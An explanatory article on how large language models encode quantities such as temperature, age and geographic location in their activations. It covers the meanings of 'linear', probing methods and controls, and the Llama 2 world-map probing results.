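# How large language models represent temperature, age and place: the geometry of quantities in their activations

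## Activations, layers and the three meanings of "linear"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what the lists should contain. Their contents result from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's billions of internal weights until its predictions fit real text well. Researchers have still found that very simple formulas can recover familiar quantities from the lists, such as the latitude of a city mentioned in the text, a person's age, or the temperature in a remark about the weather.

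An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. A sentence about 20 degrees gives one point and a sentence about 90 degrees another. The points for temperatures in between might lie along a straight or bent line, a coil or a ring. Papers often call the arrangement "linear", but they use the word in at least three senses, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

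### One sentence on its way through a model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They used 150 sentences like "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with varying temperatures.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The weather sentence becomes roughly eight tokens, one of which is "70". The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and gives each one a vector of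 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector for "outside" is the same in every sentence that contains the word, so it holds no information about the 70.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final step turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next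 token from these scores.

Here, an activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. In these models, attention can bring a token information only from the tokens before it. So at every layer, the activation at "Today" is the same whether the sentence later mentions 7 degrees or 70. The activation at "outside", the last token, can depend on the number, but only because attention carries information from the token "70". Bhalla and colleagues took their activations from the last token, at layer 19.

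In a model with 32 layers, a sentence of eight tokens produces about 250 activations, one per token at each layer, and "how the model represents temperature" could refer to any of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear structure is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside the model, the concept and the data. Much of the literature does not specify all four.

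### Concepts as directions, and as curves

There is no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 coordinates to represent temperature. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the model's weights to match, would change nothing the model does. The individual axes are therefore not special, so researchers look for directions that combine many coordinates.

The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that each concept corresponds to such a direction, and that the strength of the concept is the length along it. Its best-known illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the modern statement, which one can write as

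activation = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each s is the strength of one concept in the text at hand. Applied to temperature, and supposing that the strength grows in step with the degrees, this makes a definite prediction. Going from 20 to 30 degrees should shift the activation by exactly the same vector as going from 80 to 90.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss most of what people write about presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed how a network can store the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays small as long as few concepts are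 present in any given text, which helps explain why simple formulas can find a temperature in an activation that also holds a lot of other information.

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The earliest use they found, from 1976, referred to the idea that the human mind lays numbers out along an imaginary line. Researchers still don't agree on what the phrase means. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers every concept, so one counterexample refutes it. It is hard to see what would refute the weak form, which covers some concepts.

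Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave counterexamples to the strong form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles, which a single direction cannot represent. They split the hypothesis into two parts, that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a few such contributions, and disputed only the first. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, accepted much of this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the earlier definition had conflated two claims, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that their intensity acts as a multiplier. Olah thought the second claim was much more important,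 and under it a circle can count as linear.

Bhalla and colleagues write the wider picture down as a sum of manifolds. A manifold, for present purposes, is a low-dimensional curve or surface on which the activations for a concept's values lie. Their model is

activation = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each m is a point on a different manifold and only a few of the many possible terms are present at once. The activation at "outside" might then be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on some other shape that has to do with weather talk, and so on. A place needs two numbers, so its manifold would be a surface. If every manifold is a ray, a straight line running out from zero, the formula turns back into the linear representation hypothesis.

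Bhalla and colleagues use this as an abstraction for reasoning and do not claim that real networks fit it. They call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, because nobody has established that activations meet the strict mathematical definition. A ring in a plot also doesn't settle which model is right. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles like that of the months can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features into too little space.

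### Open, straight, decodable

Olah uses "linear" to describe how concepts combine. This leaves open what shape the values of a single concept form. For quantities, the word causes the most confusion when it describes that shape, so three claims need to be kept separate.

One meaning of "linear" is that the values form an open curve, with two ends, rather than a ring. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows why one would expect this of temperature or age. If values and activations correspond one to one, and a small change in either means a small change in the other, then the activations must be connected in the same way as the values. A range of values gives a curve with two ends, and a cycle such as the calendar gives a loop. The argument doesn't limit how much the curve can bend.

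A stronger claim is that the curve is straight. This is what the original one-direction hypothesis requires.

The remaining claim is that the value is linearly decodable. This means you can multiply each of the 4,096 coordinates by its own weight and add the results, usually with a constant, to get the temperature. This weighted sum is called a linear probe, and the value counts as decodable if the probe also works on sentences that weren't used to choose the weights.

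A linear formula can read a value correctly even when the points representing the values don't lie on a line. In a toy example with two coordinates instead of 4,096, suppose 0 degrees is at (0, 0), 50 degrees at (1, 0.5) and 100 degrees at (2, 0). The curve through these points rises and then falls. A probe with weights (50, 0) multiplies the first coordinate by 50 and ignores the second, so it returns 0, 50 and 100, the correct temperatures.

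| Point | Coordinates | Probe reading | On the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | (0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| 50 degrees | (1, 0.5) | 50 | yes |
| 100 degrees | (2, 0) | 100 | yes |
| Halfway along the straight path from 0 to 100 | (1, 0) | 50 | no |

The probe gives the correct reading for all three temperatures, although their points do not lie on a straight line. It also gives 50 for the point (1, 0), which corresponds to no temperature, because that point differs from the real 50-degree point only in the coordinate the probe does not use. With 4,096 coordinates, a curve can bend in 4,095 independent directions without changing the reading. These bends matter to anyone who wants to alter an activation as well as read it. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes a small network trained on images of a car on a hill.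 The network's output became garbled when its activations moved along straight paths that left the curve.

A straight line also doesn't guarantee accurate linear decoding. If the three temperatures lie on a straight line but are unevenly spaced, at (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 0), any linear probe that gets 0 and 100 right wrongly gives 75 for the middle one. A linear probe can decode values on a straight line accurately only if equal steps in value cover equal distances along the line. Accurate linear decoding does rule out a ring, because a ring must place the highest value beside the lowest, and neighbouring points have nearly the same coordinates and so get nearly the same reading.

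### Looking at the shape

To find out whether a curve bends, researchers have to look at the activations themselves, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three of these directions, called principal components, gives a picture of a cloud that occupies thousands of dimensions.

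A picture that shows only the first few components can hide a curve's shape. In the toy example, the first component is the horizontal axis and holds 92% of the variance, but the bend is entirely in the other 8%. Someone who kept only the first component would see three evenly spaced points on a line and conclude that the curve was straight. Modell and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B, where the circles of days and months look fairly flat in the first two components but rise and fall along the third. Olah also warns that what looks like noise in the later components may be essential to the geometry.

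A real quantity behaves like the toy one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, they needed six components to cover 95% of the variance, whereas a straight line would have needed one. Bhalla and colleagues correctly cite this result as a case of "linear topology", by which they mean an open curve. They also label temperature and age "line" in their list of shapes, but this doesn't mean they found either curve to be straight, since they describe the shapes in general as curved and often nonlinear.

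Modell and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a quantity along a curve instead of a straight line because layers can read more from a curve. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. On a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the value. In the toy example, the second coordinate is 0 at both extremes and 0.5 in the middle, so a layer could use it directly to detect mild weather. Curves that wind through more dimensions allow weighted sums to produce more complicated functions of the value. This argument explains why bends would be useful, but it does not show that training produced them for that reason.

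Decodability is also by far the easiest of these properties to find. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on two-digit addition and multiplication. For each intermediate quantity, they checked whether it was decodable, whether it formed a definite shape, whether the shape belonged to that quantity or came from a related one, and whether the model's answer depended on it. In the unadjusted activations, the quantity was decodable in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. The third check covered 1,330 cases, including repeats with adjusted activations. In 81% of these the shape appeared to come from a related quantity, and only 46 passed all four checks. Kumar and colleagues consider 46 a conservative count because a case had to clear a separate threshold at every stage. The weather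 sentence may present the same problem, because a formula that recovers "70 degrees" from it may be recovering only the number 70.

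## Reading a quantity with a linear probe

Most of the evidence that language models represent quantities comes from linear probes. Fitting a probe is routine, but interpreting a good score is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the quantity it is meant to predict.

### From sentences to weights

A researcher building a probe for age starts with sentences that differ, as far as possible, only in the age they state. If the sentences about older people also mentioned grandchildren, the probe might respond to those mentions instead of to age. Bhalla and colleagues filled in the template "They are {age} years old." with 99 ages.

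The next choice is which token's activations to read. Bhalla and colleagues used the last token, the full stop, whose starting vector is the same in all 99 sentences. The task would be easier at the token "70", since the starting vectors for "70" and "71" already differ. Names often span several tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used the last token of each name in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art through Meta's Llama 2 models, and saved the activations at every layer. The activations at each layer form a table with one row per example and one column per coordinate. For the age sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, the table has 99 rows and 4,096 columns.

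The researcher sets some of the rows aside for testing and fits a separate probe to the rest at each layer. The usual method is ridge regression, which looks for the weights w and the constant b that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − b − w·aᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the age in sentence i and aᵢ is the activation. The product w·aᵢ is the probe's weighted sum, so the first part of the expression is the total squared error. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. If you first subtract each column's average from the column, and the average age from the ages, the constant drops out and the best weights are

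w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

where A is the table, Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, y is the list of ages, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With more columns than rows, AᵀA has no inverse. Adding λ along its diagonal gives it one.

To see what the penalty does, suppose there is only one sentence, with activation (1, 2) and target 10, and the probe has no constant. Infinitely many weights give exactly 10, including (10, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 4). With a tiny λ, ridge regression picks weights very close to (2, 4), the exact solution with the smallest sum of squares. With λ = 5, it picks (1, 2) and predicts 5. The penalty therefore singles out one solution, but it also pulls the prediction away from an exact fit, an effect called shrinkage (*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, 2023).

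A ridge probe tends to read a quantity from directions in which the activations vary a lot, because the penalty shrinks its weights less there. If s² is the sum of squares of the centred activations along a principal component, ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the weight that an unpenalised fit would put along that component. It keeps 90% where s² is nine times λ and 10% where s² is a ninth of λ.

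To choose λ, Gurnee and Tegmark used leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of several values of λ, this method predicts every training example with a probe fitted to all the others. They kept the value with the smallest error, without using the test examples.

### Two scores

The most common score is R², which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

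where ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i and ȳ is the average of the true values. Guessing the average gives 0, and on held-out examples the score can be negative. If the true ages are 20, 40, 60 and 80 and the probe predicts 50, 70, 90 and 110, every error is 30 years. The squared errors add up to 3,600 against a total variation of 2,000, so R² is −0.8.

The predictions for the four ages above are still in perfect order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. Spearman correlation replaces the true values and the predictions with their ranks, then correlates the ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of example i and n is the number of examples. A completely reversed order would score −1.

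If the Spearman correlation is high but R² is much lower, the activations probably keep the values in order, but the probe gets the scale, starting point or spacing wrong. The unevenly spaced line in the previous section is a mild case, where predictions of 0, 75 and 100 for true temperatures of 0, 50 and 100 give a Spearman correlation of 1 and an R² of 0.875.

### Ninety-nine ages and 4,096 coordinates

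The probe's fit to its own training sentences is uninformative here. An exact fit requires 4,096 weights that satisfy 99 equations, one per sentence. Such weights exist for any target values, as long as no sentence's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that this is generally the case when coordinates outnumber examples. The exact solutions then form a space whose dimension is the number of coordinates minus the number of examples, which is 3,997 for the ages.

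If we shuffle the ages, so that the sentence about a 70-year-old has the label 12 and the sentence about a 12-year-old has the label 55, the equations still have exact solutions. They would also have exact solutions if the labels were 99 telephone numbers. Each of these exact probes has a training R² of 1, and a ridge probe with a small enough penalty gets arbitrarily close to 1.

A probe that fits its training data perfectly can still be a good one. Hastie and colleagues show that the exact solution with the smallest weights can predict new examples well, especially when the quantity lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Only a test on examples left out of the fit can distinguish a probe trained on real ages from one trained on shuffled ages.

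A linear probe is less able to memorise its labels when there is more data. Gurnee and Tegmark had 37,539 historical figures and activations with at most 8,192 coordinates, so their probe had too few weights to fit arbitrary labels exactly. They still warn that a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a good deal.

### What to hold out

If there is only one sentence per age, every test sentence has an age that was absent from training. But when each age has ten templates, a random split could put "They are 43 years old" in the training set and "She has just turned 43" in the test set. The probe could then do well by storing a separate answer for each age. To prevent this, all the sentences about one age have to go in the same set.

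Leaving a whole range of values out of the training set is a harder test of a probe than leaving out a single age, such as 43, while keeping 42 and 44. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one century of historical figures at a time because a model might have only a yes-or-no feature for each century, which a probe could weight to produce passable dates. They scored each prediction by the share of all figures whose predicted dates were closer to that figure's true date, which is 0 at best and 0.5 for random guesses. Withholding a century raised this error only from 0.115 to 0.119 in the largest model. The error rose more for place names when whole countries were withheld. Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, because a model could also have yes-or-no features whose boundaries don't coincide with centuries.

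A probe can fail on a held-out range because it memorised its training data or because the curve bends, so the failure is hard to interpret. The toy example of the previous section shows the second case. There, 0, 50 and 100 degrees sit at (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (2, 0). The smallest weights that fit the first two points are (40, 20), which give 80 degrees for the third. The weights (50, 0) fit all three points, but the first two provide no reason to prefer them.

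### Random labels and random networks

Shuffling the labels also shows how high a probe can score by chance. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes the standard test, which is to permute the training labels, refit the probe with the same settings and score it on test examples with their true labels. For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats this ten times and reports one minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the average error of the shuffled-label probes, so a probe that does no better than those trained on shuffled labels scores 0.

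Luck affects a probe's score most when researchers try many layers and report the best. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes on four models' activations to predict whether an answer to a medical question was correct, with a score on which guessing gives 0.5. Probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, but in one case the best layer reached 0.622. Probes with the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, which is still higher, but by less than the average suggests. Researchers who report the best of 32 layers should compare it with the best of the same 32 layers using shuffled labels.

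*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a different kind of random label, which is assigned to each word and stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these labels are meaningless, a probe can predict them on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they called the gap between a probe's real score and its control score selectivity. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network probe did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its real-task accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

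Accuracy and selectivity can also favour different layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Newer models show a similar gap between the two measures. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In the early layers, its linear probes recovered the dictionary form of English words with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but with selectivity close to zero. For grammatical features such as tense and number, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

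A control task for age might assign an arbitrary number to each age, such as 12 to every sentence about a 43-year-old, and then test the probe on new sentences about the same ages. If the researcher has held out whole ages, no probe can succeed at the control task, because the training data contains no information about the number assigned to a new age. Control tasks are therefore most useful when the same values have to appear in both the training and test sets.

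Researchers disagree about how to interpret the control score. Hewitt and Liang attribute it to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The suggested explanation is that activations can contain information relevant to the labels even when the labels are random. Activations usually identify the word, so a probe that uses this information is reading something the activations contain. On this view, a high control score is a warning about the whole experiment, and the probe may not be at fault.

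Researchers can also design random labels to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by reading position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this second control. A study of age could similarly shuffle ages only among those with the same number of digits, to test whether the probe reads more than the digit count.

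One can also randomise the network and keep the real labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper describes a probe on BERT, an older language model, that predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, even though the network's weights were random. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, and a probe can use those differences. The paper recommends comparing every result with the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. For single-token ages, this comparison is most useful when the same ages appear in the training and test sets. In an untrained network, the starting vectors for "43" and "44" are unrelated, so a probe would have no basis for predicting an age it had not seen.

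### Other probes and other prompts

A weighted sum may miss information that a more flexible formula could use, so Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted small neural networks with 256 hidden units to the same activations. In their largest model, this raised R² for the death years of historical figures only from 0.835 to 0.839. In the smallest model, it lowered R² for the dates of news headlines from 0.564 to 0.467. They took the lack of improvement as strong evidence that models represent time and place linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable. Only the claim about decodability follows, because a linear probe can read a quantity exactly from a bent curve, as in the toy example, and then no other probe can improve on it.

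Fitting probes with far fewer weights also helps. Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto their k largest principal components and fitted probes to those k numbers. With k = 5, a probe for the 99 ages would have five weights and a constant, and could not in general fit shuffled ages. If it fitted the real ages, that would show that age accounts for a visible part of the variation in the activations. Failure would be weaker evidence, since a model may store a quantity in directions of small variance. In the Llama 2 models, Spearman correlation rose much faster with k than R² did. Gurnee and Tegmark interpret this to mean that the leading components already represent time and place in the model's own coordinates, and that the probe needs many more weights to convert these into years or degrees of latitude.

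Finally, a probe's results may depend on the wording of the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark put various texts in front of the names and recorded new activations each time. A question asking for the relevant fact made little difference, but ten random tokens lowered the scores considerably. Probes dated headlines more accurately when they read the activations at a full stop added to the end rather than at the last word. A stricter test is to train a probe on one template and apply it unchanged to another. If it fails there but a new probe trained on the second template succeeds, the model may represent the quantity in different directions in the two contexts, or in the same direction with a different offset.

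### Decodable, but shared

None of these checks shows that a probe reads the quantity it is named after. In "They are 70 years old", the age, the number 70 and the years left until 100 each determine the other two exactly. If you fit a ridge probe with a constant to the years left, you get the age probe with the signs of its weights reversed and a different constant, and R² is identical. Scores on these sentences therefore can't show which quantity the probe reads.

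In arithmetic, one can measure how common such ties are, because one can list all the intermediate quantities. In the arithmetic study described earlier, Kumar and colleagues listed 108 of them, such as carries, digits and partial products. They tested each at five layers of three models, always at the equals sign before the answer. These tests make up the 1,620 cases, 89% of which were decodable.

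That figure counts cases that passed a fairly lenient test, and is not a measure of held-out accuracy. For each quantity, Kumar and colleagues averaged the activations for each value and looked for the directions in which the averages differed. They kept a direction if the averages differed more along it than in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels, and they called the quantity decodable if they kept at least one direction. The median number of directions kept was nine, and the maximum was 199.

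They then compared the sets of directions for different quantities. Depending on the model and task, between 78% and 91% of pairs were more closely aligned than random sets of the same size. This comparison may overstate the sharing somewhat, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Two sets of directions taken from them would tend to overlap more than random ones even if the quantities were unrelated. The arithmetic also explains much of the overlap. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, which also determines the carry, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by reading the 21.

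A probe would therefore be expected to reach high accuracy whether the model represents the last digit separately or represents only the 21, so high accuracy does not favor either explanation. To separate them, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of a quantity's known relatives from the activations and fitted the shapes again. The evidence for a distinctive shape in the last digit of a product did not rise after the removal in any of the 30 cases with a verdict, so they classed the shape as inherited. The method requires a list of relatives in advance. For arithmetic the list follows from the rules of multiplication, but for age or temperature someone would have to decide what belongs on it. Whether the model uses what a probe can read is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the activations.

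### Finding a bend with two probes

A single linear probe can read a bent curve perfectly, so its score does not show whether the curve bends. The bend can be detected by fitting one probe to the lower part of the range and another to the upper part, then comparing their directions. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the toy example, the smallest weights for the stretch from 0 to 50 degrees are (40, 20), and for the stretch from 50 to 100 they are (40, −20) with a constant of 20. Their cosine is 0.6, although the single probe (50, 0) reads the whole range without error.

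Real probes also differ because of noise. With thousands of coordinates, many different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions, and the fitted set depends on the sample. The comparison therefore needs as its benchmark the cosine between two probes fitted to separate halves of the data for the same range.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied this test to MolmoBot, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. One probe read the distance from the gripper to its target below 15 centimetres, and another read it between 15 and 70 centimetres. The cosine between them was 0.04. Two probes for the same range, fitted to different halves of the simulated houses, had a cosine of only about 0.18. The 0.04 should therefore be compared with 0.18 rather than 1, which makes it weaker evidence that the model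 uses completely separate codes for the two ranges.

Two further results strengthen the case. When the same study generated artificial activations that stored distance along a single direction, the near and far probes had a cosine of 0.92, so fitting probes to separate ranges does not by itself make them perpendicular. The study also removed directions from the real activations one at a time. Removing 32 far-range directions lowered R² for far distances from 0.84 to almost zero but left R² for near distances at 0.71. Removing near-range directions instead lowered R² much more for near distances than for far ones.

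The cosine alone would not have been enough to show that the two ranges need separate probes. For the direction from the gripper to the target in the same model, the near and far probes had a cosine of 0.081, again below the benchmark, which was 0.130. But separate probes read the direction hardly any better than a single one, and the study concludes that one probe suffices. A low cosine can also arise when some other property of the examples differs between the two ranges. In a set of age sentences, for instance, the change from one digit to two falls entirely within the lower range. The set's 99 sentences would also leave only about 25 examples for each half of each range, too few for a reliable benchmark, so a serious test for age would need many more templates.

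### Right angles from random data

Right angles deserve particular caution because they are common in spaces with many dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* against two studies of how models represent categories. Those studies had reported that the direction for "animal" was at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and that related categories formed the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles and polytopes when they used nonsense categories made of unrelated objects, and when they replaced the trained weights with a matrix of random numbers. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

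They explain that the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, which is 1/64, or 0.016, for 4,096 coordinates. The studies had also applied whitening, a transformation that stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. This pushes most pairs still closer to a right angle. A random point in so many dimensions also almost never falls inside the solid spanned by a modest number of others, so nearly any set of points will look like the corners of a polytope.

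The objection applies to any claim that a model represents two quantities, or two ranges of one quantity, in orthogonal directions. Two unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero, but so would two bad estimates of the same direction, which is why the robot study needed its benchmark and artificial activations. The objection is weaker against a probe that predicts ages it was not fitted to. Random points would not tend to place 43 between 42 and 44, so a good score on held-out ages requires some order in the activations, even if that order reflects the numbers rather than age.

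## Place: latitude and longitude from place names

Researchers recovered maps from text before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan reported in 2009 that ordinary language encodes geographical information, and in 2012 Louwerse and Benesh found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, so how often two names appear near each other roughly indicates the distance between the places. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the early studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* looked for the coordinates of cities in language models with at most 345 million weights, and concluded that the models held limited geographic information.

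In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the search with many more places and much larger models, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Most later work on place builds on their results.

### Three maps

Their world dataset has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough sign that a model would have read about them. A second dataset has 29,997 places in the United States, including counties, colleges and postal districts. The third has 19,838 places in New York City, such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing.

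They gave the model each name on its own and took the activation at the name's last token. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They reworded these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of the state or province. But attention can still carry that information forward to the last token, so a probe could predict the approximate location of these places from the state or province alone.

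The table gives R² on held-out places for probes fitted to activations from 60% of the way through each model. The first number in each cell is for a linear ridge probe and the second is for a small neural network.

| Places | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
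| New York City | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

An R² of 0.911 leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 30% (the square root of 0.089) of the standard deviation of the places' coordinates. For New York the same calculation gives 80%, even in the largest model, so the probe does only a little better than always guessing the middle of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to come last because few people write about places such as the Borden Avenue Bridge. New York is also the dataset on which the largest model gained most over the smaller ones, and they suggest that still larger models might form detailed maps of single cities.

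The amount of training text probably matters as well. Pythia, an older series of models, scored far lower than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

The neural network probes hardly improved on the linear ones, and for New York they did worse. As with the dates in the previous section, this comparison measures how well the probes can decode location and doesn't establish the shape of the model's map.

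The model represents a place's location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting a question about the location before the name made little difference to the scores, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or in New York. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model makes the location available in every case because it may help predict whatever text follows the name. Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores, but by less than putting ten random tokens in front of them did. Capitals change how the tokenizer splits a name, which probably makes it harder for the model to recognise.

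### A map that the probe could supply

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection to their own result. A model might have no map, only a yes-or-no feature for each country that is on when the text names a place there. A probe could still produce a good world map from these features, because its training data contain the coordinates.

Take two countries with two places each. The places in the first lie at latitudes 40 and 44, and those in the second at 60 and 64. The model represents the first country with the direction d₁ and the second with d₂, both of length 1 and at right angles, and it represents nothing else about the four places. A probe with the weights

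w = 42d₁ + 62d₂

reads 42 for both places in the first country and 62 for both places in the second. Every error is 2 degrees, so the squared errors add up to 16. The total variation around the average latitude of 52 is 416, and R² is 1 − 16/416, or 0.96. The model in this example has no information about where either country lies or about where a place lies within it. The probe learned the countries' latitudes from the labels.

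A random split of places into training and test sets can't detect whether a probe relies on features for countries, because nearly every country will have places in both sets. The high score for the world dataset is therefore weaker evidence for a map than it looks. The United States dataset avoids this problem because all its places are in one country, but a probe could instead rely on features for the 48 contiguous states, or for the five boroughs in the case of New York.

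A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would measure how much of the score country features can account for. It would move each country, with all its places, to a random position on the globe and refit the probe. A probe that adds up country features would do about as well on the scrambled map as on the real one, but a probe that reads a coordinate shared by all countries would do much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark instead withheld whole countries from the probe's training data.

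### Withholding a country

An error of 500 kilometres is serious on the East Coast of the United States but small in Siberia. The test therefore uses proximity error, the same measure as for the dates of historical figures, which takes account of how crowded a region is. For a place, it is the share of all places whose predicted positions lie closer to the true location than the place's own prediction does. If the probe puts Lyon 200 kilometres from its true location, and 30 of 1,000 places have predicted positions closer than that to the real Lyon, Lyon's proximity error is 0.03. Random predictions average 0.5.

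For each country, they fitted a probe on the places outside it, then averaged the error over countries. They did the same with American states and the boroughs of New York. The table shows the results for the 70B model.

| Places | What they withheld | Error with it in the training data | Error with it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | one country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | one state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
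| New York City | one borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes get worse but remain clearly better than random. The smaller models show the same pattern. Increasing model size only slightly reduces the error on withheld countries, from 0.170 in the 7B model to 0.156 in the 13B model.

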